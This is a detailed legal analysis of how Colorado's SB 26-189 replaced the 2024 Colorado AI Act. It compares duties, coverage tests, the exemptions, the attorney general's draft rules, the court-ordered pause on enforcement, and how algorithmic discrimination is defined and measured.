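# What Colorado dropped when SB 26-189 replaced its 2024 AI Act

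## The two laws and how one replaced the other

In May 2026 Colorado replaced its law on the use of artificial intelligence in decisions about jobs, homes, credit and similar matters. The old law, Senate Bill 24-205 (the 2024 Act, commonly called the Colorado AI Act), required companies to look for discrimination in their systems and take reasonable care to prevent it. Senate Bill 26-189 (the 2026 Act) mostly requires companies to tell people that a system played a part in a decision. Anyone the decision goes against can then correct wrong data and ask for a human to review the decision. The 2026 Act applies to decisions made from January 1, 2027.

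The 2026 Act dropped the 2024 Act's central duty, which was to use reasonable care to protect consumers from "algorithmic discrimination", the 2024 Act's term for unlawful differential treatment or impact on a protected group that results from the use of AI. It also dropped the risk management program and the impact assessment, a written analysis of a system's purpose, data, performance and discrimination risks that companies would have had to repeat every year. The 2026 Act entitles a person who receives an unfavorable decision to a plain-language description of the decision and of the system's role in it, instead of the principal reasons for the decision that the 2024 Act required. Colorado's ordinary anti-discrimination statutes apply under both laws.

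A rental application can illustrate the main terms in both laws. A woman applies for an apartment in Denver. The landlord runs her application through another company's screening software, which returns a low score, and the landlord turns her down. The software company is the *developer*, meaning whoever makes or substantially modifies the system. The landlord is the *deployer*, meaning whoever uses the system in decisions about people. The refusal is a *consequential decision*, one that affects a person's access to, or terms for, a listed good such as a home, a job, a loan or insurance. The 2024 Act called the software a "high-risk AI system" if it made such a decision or was a substantial factor in it. The 2026 Act calls it "covered ADMT" (automated decision-making technology) if it materially influences the decision. The two laws define these terms somewhat differently, but both cover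 the Denver landlord.

### Two years from signature to replacement

Colorado Governor Jared Polis signed *Senate Bill 24-205* on May 17, 2024. In his signing statement, he worried about the law's effect on a young industry, objected that it regulated the results of AI use regardless of intent, and asked legislators to rework it before it took effect. Its main duties were due to start on February 1, 2026.

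Legislators failed twice in 2025 to rework the 2024 act. An amending bill, SB 25-318, failed in the regular session that spring. In an August special session, legislators again could not agree on the substance and passed only SB 25B-004, which delayed the start date to June 30, 2026.

That autumn a working group took over. It included lawmakers, the governor's office, the attorney general's office and other interested parties, according to Mondaq's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law*. The group published a proposal on March 17, 2026, which its own members thought needed more work. The resulting bill appeared on May 1, less than two weeks before the session ended, and advanced very quickly.

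Accounts differ on when the legislature finally passed it. The official record, the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), settles the matter:

| Date (2026) | Step | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| May 1 | Introduction in the Senate | |
| May 5 | Senate business committee sends the bill on | 5–0 |
| May 7 | Senate passes it on third reading | 34–1 |
| May 9 | House passes it on third reading | 57–6 |
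| May 12 | Senate accepts the House's change and passes the bill again | 34–1 |
| May 14 | Governor signs | |

The bill reached final passage on May 12. The record marks the House's third reading on May 9 "No Amendments", but that was not final passage, because the House Judiciary Committee had amended the bill on May 8 and both chambers must pass the same text. The amendment, in the Colorado General Assembly's *House Committee of Reference Amendment*, made a small correction to the clause on effective dates.

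### Who wanted the change

Senate Majority Leader Robert Rodriguez sponsored both the 2024 Act and SB 26-189, the latter with Senate President James Coleman. They argued in the Colorado Senate Democrats' *Senate Approves Legislation to Establish Colorado's Regulatory Framework on Automated Decision-Making Technology* that people who lose out on a home or a job because of automated technology deserve to know the criteria and to correct mistakes, and that the new bill achieves this without being "onerous" for developers and the businesses that use their products. The Colorado House Democrats made a similar argument and credited the state's AI task force with the groundwork.

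Businesses had pressed for a lighter law since 2024, and by May 2026 the bill left out most of what they disliked, but their support was still uneven. The Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB26-189* (2026), the minutes of the Senate committee hearing on May 5, records the Colorado Technology Association and the Colorado Hospital Association as supporting the bill. The Colorado Chamber of Commerce and the Consumer Data Industry Association, which represents credit bureaus and background-check companies, asked for amendments.

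Consumer and labor groups split in much the same way. The ACLU of Colorado, the Colorado Cross-Disability Coalition and the state's largest teachers' union, the Colorado Education Association, supported the bill. Consumer Reports, the workers' rights group Towards Justice, a local of the Communications Workers of America and the Boulder Area Labor Council wanted it amended. The minutes list no witness as opposed, but that doesn't show enthusiasm for the bill. A federal court had frozen enforcement of the 2024 Act eight days before the hearing, so the Act's defenders were probably choosing between a narrower law and one that nobody would enforce.

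The 2026 Act addressed the complaint in Polis's signing statement, since it contains no separate duty aimed at discriminatory results. Polis was still wary of technology regulation, though. *Information Technology and Artificial Intelligence* (Vivek, 2026), a summary by the legislature's staff, notes that he vetoed another bill from the same session, HB 26-1210, which would have restricted the use of surveillance data to set prices and wages.

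### The half-year between the laws

Many summaries, including ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*, say that Colorado scrapped the 2024 Act before it could take effect on June 30, 2026. This fairly describes what companies experienced, but it leaves out six months of the Act's legal history.

Section 5 of the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* holds back nearly the whole act, including the repeal, until January 1, 2027. A few pieces took effect on signature:

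- the instructions to the attorney general to write rules on disclosures and consumer rights
- a provision on joining parties to lawsuits
- a power for the insurance commissioner to update rules on insurers' notices
- the funding, the effective-date section itself and a standard closing clause.

None of these repeals or postpones the 2024 Act's duties. The 2025 delay had set those duties to begin on June 30, 2026, and nothing later moved the date. On a plain reading, then, the 2024 Act came into force on June 30 and stays in force through December 31, 2026. (The legislature's web page for the bill lists an effective date of May 14, 2026. That is correct only for the pieces above.)

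This is a reading of the text, not a court's ruling, but the attorney general's office seems to share it. The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026), issued in August, cites § 6-1-1707 "as enacted by SB24-205" as one source of the office's authority. The office would be unlikely to rely on that section if it thought the section had ceased to exist in May. It may also have needed the section, because the 2026 Act's general rulemaking power, § 6-1-1706(5), is missing from the list of provisions that took effect early. The list instead includes § 6-1-1706(6), on joining parties, possibly because someone forgot to update a number.

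Nobody enforced the 2024 Act while it was in force. The Act ruled out private lawsuits and let only the attorney general enforce it, and the attorney general, Phil Weiser, had agreed to wait. Elon Musk's company xAI had sued in April to block the Act, and on April 24 Weiser joined xAI and the US Justice Department in asking the court to pause the case. In the motion, which StateScoop quotes, Weiser said he did not intend to enforce the 2024 Act or a replacement until the rulemaking was over.

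Three days later, the US District Court for the District of Colorado's *Minute Order* (2026) made that intention binding. It forbids Weiser to start enforcement or an investigation over any violation that occurs up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction. xAI has until 28 days after the final adoption of the rules to make that request. On this reading, a company that skipped its impact assessment in September 2026 was breaking a law in force, but the court had barred the only official who could enforce it from doing so.

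The order also covers any replacement that the legislature enacted in the same session, which means the 2026 Act. If the attorney general adopts final rules on December 31, 2026, xAI's deadline would be January 28, 2027. The court would then need time to decide, and another 14 days would follow its decision. Unless the court changes the order or the case ends first, the attorney general will also be unable to enforce the 2026 Act against violations in its first weeks, and quite possibly its first months.

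### The main provisions side by side

The table compares the two laws as enacted. All section numbers are from title 6, article 1 of the Colorado Revised Statutes, so "§ 1702" is short for § 6-1-1702. Because the 2026 Act reuses the old numbers, the same number often refers to different provisions in the two columns.

| Provision | 2024 Act | 2026 Act | Result | In one line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
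| Duty of care, developers | § 1702(1) | none | Removed | Reasonable care against foreseeable algorithmic discrimination |
| Duty of care, deployers | § 1703(1) | none | Removed | The same duty for companies that use the systems |
| Risk management program | § 1703(2) | none | Removed | A standing process to find, document and reduce discrimination risks |
| Impact assessments | § 1703(3)(a)–(f) | none | Removed | Due yearly and within 90 days of a major modification |
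| Annual discrimination review | § 1703(3)(g) | none | Removed | A yearly check that each system is not discriminating |
| Reports to the attorney general | §§ 1702(5), 1703(7) | none | Removed | Companies had 90 days to report discrimination they discovered |
| Public website statements | §§ 1702(4), 1703(5) | none | Removed | Which systems a company makes or uses, and how it manages the risks |
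| Document requests | §§ 1702(7), 1703(9) | none | Removed | The attorney general could call for assessments and developer documents |
| "You are dealing with AI" notice | § 1704 | none | Removed | A separate 2026 law, HB 26-1263, has a similar rule for chatbots |
| Developer's documents for deployers | § 1702(2)–(3) | § 1702(1) | Weakened | Uses, data and limits stay; bias testing and mitigation drop out |
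| Notice before a decision | § 1703(4)(a) | § 1704(1)–(2) | Weakened | A prominent public posting is now enough |
| Explanation after a bad decision | § 1703(4)(b)(I) | § 1704(3) | Weakened | The system's role replaces the principal reasons; 30-day deadline |
| Correction of personal data | § 1703(4)(b)(II) | § 1705(1) | Kept | Now on request, and not for opinions, predictions or scores |
| Human review | § 1703(4)(b)(III) | §§ 1701(15), 1705(1) | Kept | A stricter definition, but only where "commercially reasonable" |
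| Enforcement by the attorney general alone | § 1706(1), (6) | §§ 1706(1), (4), 1709(1) | Kept | Neither law lets individuals sue under it |
| Notice of product changes | none | § 1702(2) | Added | Developers must tell deployers about material updates |
| General record keeping | none | §§ 1702(4), 1703 | Added | Three years of records that show compliance |
| Time to fix violations | none | § 1706(3) | Added | 60 days where a cure is possible; ends in 2030 |
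| Sharing of fault | none | § 1707(2), (5) | Added | Courts divide fault for discrimination between developer and deployer |
| Limits on indemnity clauses | none | § 1707(7) | Added | Contracts cannot shift a company's own discrimination liability |
| Mandatory rules | none | §§ 1704(4), 1705(3) | Added | Rules were optional before; some are now due by January 1, 2027 |

Some of these marks are debatable. Human review could count as stronger, because the 2026 Act requires a trained reviewer who can override the decision and does not default to the system's output, while the 2024 Act required only "human review". It could also count as weaker, because a deployer can now refuse it because of cost, whereas the old test was technical feasibility. Correction is also debatable. The fixed period for fixing violations is new, but the 2024 Act gave a defense to companies that found and cured their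 own violations and followed a recognized risk framework.

Nearly all of the removed provisions applied whether or not anyone had complained. This is typical of risk-based regulation, which requires companies to look for harm and reduce it before and during a system's use. The consumer-facing part of the 2026 Act is notice-based, meaning that the company informs people and anything further depends on what they do with the information.

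### The attorney general's rules

How useful that information will be depends partly on regulations. The 2026 Act requires the attorney general to adopt rules by January 1, 2027 on what deployers must disclose after an adverse outcome (a denial, a loss or materially worse terms) and on the rights to correction and human review. The attorney general may also adopt rules on the rest of the act, including what "materially influence" means. The legislature gave the Department of Law, which the attorney general heads, $46,190 to carry out the act in its first budget year and assumed the work would take 0.4 of a full-time post.

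The Colorado Attorney General's office took informal comments until July 13, according to its *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*, and filed its first draft, which also covers the new chatbot law, on August 11, 2026. In the accompanying notice, the Colorado Department of Law offered two competing tests for "materially influence", one of which would leave many more systems outside the law. It also asked whether developers should have to disclose what testing they did, or that they did none. Such a rule would restore a little of what the 2024 Act required.

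The office had promised any revised draft by September 23, but the interim draft is dated October 6. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, acknowledged "constructive revisions" but objected that the draft keeps January 1, 2027 as its effective date. The cover letter said the attorney general would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust. Crenshaw replied that this statement is not binding and asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations or, failing that, for the promise to be included in the rules. The complaint has some force, since companies cannot build disclosures to a standard that does not yet exist, though the court order makes the problem less pressing while it lasts.

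The public hearing took place on October 26, the day written comments were due. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reported that technology, banking and other business groups pressed for more time and warned of conflicts with existing laws. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) sent a lawyer to testify and urged stronger rules in comments filed jointly with the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay. No final text had appeared by early December 2026, which left the attorney general less than four weeks to meet the statutory deadline.

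## Which systems, decisions and companies each law covers

Nearly every duty in either law depends on how much software affected a decision about a person. For those duties to apply, the software had to be a "substantial factor" in the decision under the 2024 Act, and it must "materially influence" the decision under the 2026 Act. If the Denver landlord's screening score doesn't meet the 2026 standard, that Act doesn't entitle the rejected applicant to notice, a description of the system or human review.

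### The two tests

Colorado's 2024 act defined a "substantial factor" as one that assisted in making a consequential decision, could alter the outcome, and came from an AI system. The definition expressly included any content, prediction or recommendation about a consumer that served as a basis for the decision. It was broader than the term suggests and covered almost any AI output a decision-maker consulted. If a loan officer looked at an AI prediction of default but refused the loan mainly because of the applicant's debts, the prediction probably still counted, because it helped with the decision and could have changed it.

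The 2026 law instead requires that the output be a "non-de minimis factor" in the decision, meaning one large enough to matter, and that it affect the outcome. Incidental, trivial and clerical uses do not count.

The 2024 definition covered outputs that could alter a decision. The 2026 definition appears to require that they do, but its text supports two readings. It lists ranking, scoring, recommending and classifying as ways of affecting an outcome, and the list ends with "meaningfully altering how a consequential decision is made", which can happen without changing the result. On one reading, a ranking that a recruiter used has affected the outcome by definition, even if the same person would have got the job without it. On the other, the ranking must still have made a difference. The legislature left the attorney general to clarify the term through presumptions, examples and "objective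 indicators".

The new term was introduced in a March 2026 proposal, and Mondaq's *The Colorado AI Policy Work Group Proposes an Updated Framework* called it a higher bar than "substantial factor". It is higher, but only a little, based on the statute's words alone.

The 2026 Act also defines the technology it covers more broadly. The 2024 Act applied to systems that infer from their inputs how to generate outputs, which probably left out software that only applies fixed rules. The 2026 Act applies to any technology that processes personal data and computes an output used to "make, guide, or assist" a decision about an individual, so a conventional program can qualify.

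Both laws exclude ordinary tools such as calculators, databases and spell-checkers. The 2024 Act made an exception when such a tool was a substantial factor in a decision. The 2026 Act drops that exception, but it does not exclude spreadsheets that use machine learning.

### How small is "de minimis"?

The two standards that the Colorado Department of Law offered in its August notice differ on this point:

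- **Standard 1:** a factor is de minimis only if its impact on the outcome is trifling, trivial or incidental. It does not become de minimis just because other factors mattered more.
- **Standard 2:** a factor is de minimis if it is not a "substantial factor". That may be so where other, independent information played a "significantly larger role".

If the landlord gives the screening score a quarter of the weight, and income and references the rest, the law covers the software under Standard 1 but may well not under Standard 2. Standard 2 reuses the 2024 Act's phrase without its definition, so "substantial" now has something like its ordinary meaning.

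Standard 1 is the more natural reading of the statute. Standard 2 fits the wording less well because few people would call a quarter of a decision de minimis. Its supporters could argue that "de minimis" must mean more than trivial, since the Act already excludes trivial uses in a separate clause, but legislators often repeat themselves.

Business groups preferred the higher threshold. SIFMA (2026), the securities industry's trade association, backed a strengthened Standard 2 and argued that automatically selecting cases for human review is not material influence. CCIA (2026), which represents technology companies, had complained in July that the statutory threshold was far lower than California's. It also asked for a presumption that general-purpose AI tools do not trigger the Act when a human keeps full authority over the decision.

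The interim draft of October 6 adopts Standard 2, according to Crenshaw's comments for the US Chamber of Commerce. This brings Colorado closer to California, whose rules apply only if technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC*, a column for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, that to show human involvement there, a company needs a reviewer who understands the output, analyzes it along with other relevant information, and has authority to change the decision. A company can use much the same evidence under Standard 2. The main difference is that a Colorado company may first have to overcome a presumption.

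### The presumption and some hard cases

Rule 6.1(A) of the October draft keeps the presumption of material influence, which was the same under both August standards. It applies when an output meets four conditions. The output must narrow the options, set a threshold, or produce a rank, score, recommendation or other inference. It must concern the individual, and it must be consistent with the outcome. The decision-maker must also have reviewed it, or the company must have used it to screen what the decision-maker saw. It is then up to the company to produce evidence against the presumption.

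Standard 1 accepted proof that the decision-maker recorded a judgment before seeing the output, never looked at the output, or decided against it. Standard 2 accepted proof that a person with enough authority and knowledge independently reviewed substantial other information, and that the outcome was consistent with that information. According to Crenshaw, the October draft accepts independent review, consistently applied cut-offs and other evidence from the time of the decision.

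The table applies these tests to some difficult cases. The results are readings of the texts, and no court has ruled on any of them.

| Case | 2024 Act | 2026 Act, Standard 1 | 2026 Act, Standard 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiter reads a software-ranked list of résumés and rejects a low-ranked applicant | In | In | In, unless the recruiter also studied the résumés |
| Landlord refuses everyone below a fixed AI score | In | In | In |
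| Program refuses everyone above an income limit that people set | Probably out | Unclear | Unclear |
| Tool only summarizes a file for a human | In, if the summary was a basis for the decision | Out | Out |
| Reviewer sees the score, studies the file and reaches the same answer | Probably in | Probably in | Probably out |

The résumé ranker is the easiest of these to classify. *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* (2026), from the employment law firm Fisher Phillips, advised companies to expect any tool that ranks or scores people to be covered. That is sound advice for a recruiter who receives 300 applications and opens only the top 20, because the ranking alone eliminated the other 280. A recruiter who reads all 300 résumés has a better argument under Standard 2 that the tool isn't covered.

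The Colorado Department of Law doesn't appear to treat human review as automatically taking a decision outside the law. Its August draft, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules*, includes an example of an employer whose software recommends promotions to two human reviewers. The employer must still send a disclosure to an employee, a software developer, who is passed over for promotion. The example illustrates what a disclosure should contain and assumes, without explaining why, that the law covers the decision.

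Whether the law covers a cut-off largely depends on who or what produces the number. On any reading, it covers an AI score that leads to automatic refusal. Income limits are less clear. The August draft gives the example of a program that denies help with closing costs to anyone earning over $75,000, and it treats the software that checks incomes as covered. Yet Standard 1 allowed a company to rebut the presumption by pointing to a documented factor "such as a GPA cut-off", and the October draft has a similar ground. Crenshaw complained that some of the October examples conflict with the grounds for rebuttal, and asked the department to confirm that "if-then" tools are not covered ADMT. That would be difficult to confirm because the statute defines the technology broadly.

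The 2024 Act covered summarizing tools because it included "any content" used as a basis for a decision. The 2026 Act clearly narrows this by excluding a tool that an individual uses solely to summarize, organize, translate, draft, route or present information for human review. A tool that describes a job applicant as a poor fit is not solely summarizing, because its summary contains an inference, which the August notice defines to include any opinion or characterization. A summary that only omits the applicant's best reference could harm the applicant as much and still fall outside the law.

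A manager might instead paste the résumés into a general-purpose chatbot and ask for a shortlist. The 2026 Act excludes chatbots only if their usage policy bans such uses and no person markets, configures or intends them for consequential decisions. The manager intends to use the chatbot for such a decision, so the exclusion probably doesn't apply.

### Does agreement show influence?

The Chamber is concerned about cases where a reviewer agrees with the software. Crenshaw objected that the presumption confuses correlation with causation. If a trained reviewer works through a file and independently reaches the software's answer, the agreement helps trigger the presumption, so a more accurate tool will trigger it more often. Crenshaw argued that the rule therefore "penalizes accuracy rather than measuring it" and weakens the incentive to have people review decisions. Crenshaw added that the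 statute requires an output to affect the outcome. The Chamber proposes deleting the consistency condition and basing the test on the reviewer's authority, knowledge and independent work.

Although agreement is poor evidence of influence, it is only one of several conditions for the presumption, and it narrows the rule. Without it, the rule would presume influence even where the decision-maker saw the output and rejected it. The careful reviewer in Crenshaw's example also has the evidence needed to rebut the presumption under Standard 2. Employers therefore still have a reason to make staff study the files, since they cannot rebut the presumption if staff just click "accept".

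The best argument for the presumption is that the company has the evidence. A rejected applicant sees only the refusal. The attorney general cannot know what a reviewer was thinking, and even reviewers may not know how much a number on the screen influenced them. The company designs the process and can record how it works. Keeping those records for thousands of decisions will cost money, which is the fairest part of the Chamber's complaint. But failing to rebut the presumption means only that the company has to inform people and consider their requests, not that it has discriminated against anyone.

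Crenshaw's point about correlation also counts against the standard the Chamber supports. Under Standard 2, a company can rebut the presumption by showing that the outcome was consistent with the other information in the file, which is again a matter of agreement, this time between the outcome and the file. If the file would justify either answer and a low score tips the reviewer toward refusal, the refusal is still consistent with the file. As long as the reviewer read everything and had authority to decide, the company may escape the law even though the score decided the outcome. At the October hearing, EPIC's lawyer, Kara Williams, complained more broadly that many of the draft rules let deployers keep avoiding responsibility.

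### Who moved in and who moved out

The next table covers the people, decisions and companies whose position changed, along with insurers, whose position mostly did not.

| Group or subject | 2024 Act | 2026 Act | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| People outside Colorado | Residents only | Anyone whom a company evaluates for an opportunity in Colorado | Wider |
| Public benefits | "An essential government service" | Essential services and public benefits, including renewals | Wider or clearer |
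| Small deployers | Partial exemption below 50 employees | No exemption | Wider |
| Banks and credit unions | Conditional exemption | No exemption | Wider |
| Insurers' insurance business | Deemed compliant | Deemed compliant | Much the same |
| Insurers as employers | Deemed compliant | Inside | Wider |
| Health-care entities under HIPAA | Narrow exemption | Largely exempt, except as employers | Narrower |
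| Legal services | Listed | Not listed | Narrower |
| Work outside employment | "An employment opportunity", undefined | Outside | Narrower |
| Housing | "Housing" | Lease or purchase of residential real estate in Colorado | Narrower |
| Prices and terms | Any significant effect on cost or terms | Only if likely to limit or fundamentally alter access | Narrower |
| Advertising, search and content moderation | Not mentioned | Excluded | Narrower |
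| Fraud prevention | Outside, unless a substantial factor | Excluded | Narrower |

**Small deployers.** The 2024 Act exempted deployers with fewer than 50 full-time employees from its requirements for risk management programs, impact assessments and public website statements. To qualify, they had to use the system as its developer intended, not train it on their own data, and pass on any suitable assessment from the developer. The 2026 Act has no such exemption, but it abolished those duties for all deployers. Zweifel-Keegan notes that it covers nonprofits too. A landlord with a dozen employees already owed notices and explanations under the 2024 Act, but the general record-keeping duty is new. Size may still matter because the August draft includes a deployer's "size and capacity" among the factors for deciding whether human review is commercially reasonable.

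**Banks.** The 2024 Act treated a bank or credit union as compliant if a regulator examined it under AI rules at least as strict as Colorado's. Those rules had to require regular audits for discrimination and steps to reduce it. The 2026 Act drops this exemption, but a lender can meet the state's disclosure duty with its federal credit notice if the notice contains everything the state requires. The Act also drops an exemption for systems developed or approved by companies under the Federal Housing Finance Agency, such as the mortgage buyers Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. The August draft defines financial services to include loans, checking accounts, money transfers and installment plans. Brokerage and investment advice are not in the definition.

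**Work.** The 2026 Act covers work only if it "creates or may create" an employer-employee relationship, and it uses the state wage law's definition of an employee. If an app drops an independent contractor because of a low rating, the contractor therefore has no rights under the Act. Under the 2024 Act, the contractor could have argued that the work was an employment opportunity. Workers who dispute their classification as contractors may still have some room to argue that they are covered, because of the words "may create".

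**Health care.** Both laws cover health-care services, but the 2026 Act exempts entities covered by HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, and contractors working for them. HIPAA covers most providers and health insurers. The 2024 Act exempted HIPAA-covered entities only for AI recommendations that took effect only if a provider acted on them and that were not high-risk. This exemption had little effect because most of the Act's duties applied only to high-risk systems.

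The exemption in the 2026 Act does not cover hiring and other employment decisions, and a provider must operate from a location in Colorado to use it. Exempt entities must give patients a general notice that they use advanced technologies. If they use covered ADMT to decide who qualifies for financial assistance, they must also describe its role and explain how to seek a correction or human review, though a general statement in advance is enough. A separate exemption covers medical devices that the Food and Drug Administration oversees.

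**Insurers.** Both laws defer to § 10-3-1104.9, an insurance statute that prohibits unfair discrimination through algorithms, predictive models and outside consumer data. An insurer subject to that statute automatically complied with the whole 2024 Act. Under the 2026 Act, it automatically complies only "in the practice of insurance", so an insurer that screens job applicants with software has the same duties as any other employer. An insurer that cannot rely on the insurance statute must send the 2026 Act's disclosure after an adverse outcome. Under the August draft, it must do so even if an outside claims administrator ran the software that denied the claim. The 2024 Act also exempted developers of insurers' AI systems, but the 2026 Act's exemption mentions only insurers and their affiliates.

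**Developers.** The 2026 Act expands the definition of developer to include companies that sell or license covered systems they did not build, and makers of components designed for such systems. It excludes component makers that do not know their component is used in one, and companies that build a tool only for themselves, though those companies may still be deployers. A developer must provide documents only for systems marketed, configured, sold or licensed for consequential decisions, which protects most makers of general-purpose models from this duty. The statute does not address cases where a screening company runs the software itself and sends the landlord only a score. In its August notice, the department asked whether the rules should make the landlord responsible for every deployer duty in such cases, and whether the screening company should have to help.

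Coverage widened mainly to include more types of companies, most importantly banks, and narrowed mainly by excluding some types of decisions. The largest loss is in health care, where most patients affected by an algorithm will get at most a general notice. If the final rules keep Standard 2, the trigger could narrow coverage further in every sector, because a deployer could exempt its decisions by having a qualified person study each file as well as the score. Some applicants would benefit from that review, but they would lose the right to learn that they had been scored.

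## The duty of care against algorithmic discrimination

The 2024 Act's central duty required developers and deployers to use reasonable care to protect consumers from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. The Act stated this duty in one sentence for developers and repeated it, slightly reworded, for deployers.

Reasonable care is the standard of ordinary negligence law, under which a driver who hits a cyclist pays damages if a careful driver would have avoided the collision. The 2024 Act's version differed in that it didn't require anyone to be harmed, so a company that skipped sensible precautions broke the law even if its software treated everyone fairly. Taking those precautions was enough to comply, even if some discrimination still occurred.

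### Who owed the duty, and for which uses

Developers and deployers both owed the duty to "consumers", which meant Colorado residents, whether or not they had bought anything from the company. The Colorado General Assembly's *Concerning Consumer Protections in Interactions with Artificial Intelligence Systems*, the enacted text of the 2024 Act, limited a developer's duty to risks arising from a system's "intended and contracted uses". The sentence that sets out the deployer's duty has no such limit.

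Suppose the Denver landlord bought the screening software to choose tenants and then also used it on applicants for a maintenance job. The landlord's duty extended to hiring, but the screening company's didn't, because it had sold the software for screening tenants.

| | Developer | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Uses covered | Intended and contracted uses | Any covered use the deployer made of the system |
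| Steps that earned a presumption of reasonable care | Documents for deployers, a public statement, reports of discrimination | Risk program, impact assessments, yearly review, notices and appeals, a public statement, reports of discrimination |
| Fewer than 50 employees | Full duty | Full duty, but usually fewer steps |

A deployer could become a developer by deliberately changing a system in a way that created a new, foreseeable risk of algorithmic discrimination. A landlord who retrained the software on the building's own eviction records might have become a developer this way, and would then have owed both a developer's and a deployer's duty of care. Changes that came from a system's continued learning did not count if the deployer had planned for them in its first impact assessment and the technical documentation described them.

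### The presumption and the defense

Companies could not tell from the term "reasonable care" alone what they had to do, so legislators attached a list of steps. In a suit by the attorney general, the court had to presume that a company had used reasonable care if it had met the other requirements in its section of the Act and any that the attorney general had added by rule. He had added none when the duties began on June 30, 2026. For a small deployer that qualified for the partial exemption, the requirements were limited to providing notices, explanations, corrections and appeals, and reporting any discrimination it discovered.

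The paperwork made a company harder to sue, but the attorney general could still rebut the presumption, for instance by showing that the company's own impact assessment recorded a serious gap between two groups and that managers filed the document and did nothing.

Read literally, the presumption of reasonable care was circular. A company qualified for it by complying with "this section", which included the duty of care itself, so the company would have had to prove reasonable care before the court could presume it. A judge would almost certainly have read "this section" to mean the section's other requirements.

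The Act also gave companies a defense against any violation, not just a breach of the duty of care. A company had to show that it had found and cured the violation through feedback it had encouraged from deployers or users, adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a system fail), or an internal review. It also had to show that it otherwise complied with a recognized risk framework. The Act named the AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology and the international standard ISO/IEC 42001. It joined them with "and", so a company relying on the named frameworks apparently had to comply with both. A company could instead comply with an equivalent framework or one the attorney general designated.

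This defense favored companies that looked for their own violations. A company that learned of a violation from a subpoena or a newspaper could not use it. An uninvited complaint from a rejected applicant might not have counted either, since an applicant isn't obviously a "user" of the software. The Act also didn't define "cure", so a company could have argued that it only had to fix the software for future applicants, which is much easier than reconsidering the people it had wrongly rejected.

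The presumption and the defense applied only in cases brought by the attorney general, so a company that kept every record the Act required could still lose a discrimination suit under another statute.

### What counted as algorithmic discrimination

The 2024 act defined algorithmic discrimination as any use of an AI system that resulted in "unlawful differential treatment or impact" that disfavored people because of a protected trait. These traits included race, sex, age, religion and disability, as well as less usual ones such as limited proficiency in English, reproductive health and veteran status. The definition covered discrimination against men as well as women, and against white people as well as Black people.

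Differential treatment means treating people differently because of a protected trait, as when a lender's model subtracts points from anyone over 60. Lawyers call this intentional discrimination, though the intent need only be to treat people differently, with or without hostility. Disparate impact comes from a rule that is neutral on its face but disadvantages one group more than another. A hiring tool that favors unbroken employment, for example, marks down more women than men because more women leave work to care for children. Since the Supreme Court's decision in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), US employment law has forbidden such a rule unless the employer can justify it by the needs of the job.

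Software blurs the line between intentional and unintentional discrimination. A model that never receives an applicant's sex can infer it from other data, even if nobody intended that. The 2024 Act avoided the question of whose intention mattered by applying to what the use of a system "results in". Governor Polis objected to this, writing that anti-discrimination laws "generally" target intentional conduct. That is a fair description of many such laws, but liability for unintended effects was more than fifty years old when he signed the Act.

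The definition required an unequal result to be "unlawful". On the natural reading, some other law had to forbid the result, so the Act created no new category of forbidden outcomes. The list of traits fits this reading imperfectly, because it includes limited English, which few anti-discrimination statutes name as a protected trait, and legislators presumably added it for a reason. No court has considered the point.

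Critics of the Act tended to leave out the word "unlawful". President Trump's December 2025 executive order on state AI laws warned that Colorado's law might force models to produce false results to avoid a "differential treatment or impact" on protected groups, but the Act's full phrase was "unlawful differential treatment or impact".

The definition had three exclusions:

- **Self-testing.** A company could use a system solely to find, reduce or prevent discrimination. An employer could feed its hiring tool pairs of invented résumés that differed only in the name, and the test itself would not count as discrimination.
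- **Widening a pool.** A company could use a system solely to bring in more applicants, customers or participants, in order to increase diversity or make up for past discrimination.
- **Private clubs.** The definition left out the acts of clubs and other establishments that are not open to the public.

The exclusion for widening a pool of applicants or customers caused most of the later trouble. In hiring, it is fairly modest. An employer might use AI to find women's engineering societies to advertise in, but the wording doesn't let the employer prefer women when choosing among applicants. The exclusion is harder to limit when it applies to customers. A bank widens its customer pool by lending to more people, so the exclusion might have protected some lending decisions themselves.

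### A worked example

An employer in Aurora uses software to screen 1,000 applicants for warehouse jobs, 500 men and 500 women. The software advances 200 of the men and 120 of the women to an interview.

| | Men | Women | Women's rate ÷ men's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual result | 200 of 500 (40%) | 120 of 500 (24%) | 0.60 |
| Result that would just reach 0.80 | 200 of 500 (40%) | 160 of 500 (32%) | 0.80 |
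| Result if the tool ignored employment gaps (invented) | 170 of 500 (34%) | 150 of 500 (30%) | 0.88 |

The 0.80 threshold comes from the "four-fifths rule", a rule of thumb that federal agencies adopted in 1978 for employment tests. They would generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. This tool's ratio is 0.60, and the women would have needed 40 more interviews to reach 0.80.

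Chance is not a plausible explanation, because a tool that treated the two groups alike would produce a gap this large less than once in ten million tries. The ratio alone can't show this because it ignores the number of applicants. If the tool had advanced 10 of 25 men and 6 of 25 women, the ratio would still be 0.60, but chance would produce a gap of that size more than one time in five. Conversely, with 5,000 applicants in each group, rates of 40% and 34% would pass the four-fifths test with a ratio of 0.85, even though chance would almost never produce that gap.

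The figures give the employer strong evidence that the tool disfavors women, but they do not prove unlawful discrimination or that anyone intended the result. In a federal employment case, they would complete only the first step. The employer could then show that what the tool measures is related to the job and necessary to the business. If the employer succeeded, the women could still win by identifying a less harmful alternative that served the employer as well and that it refused to adopt.

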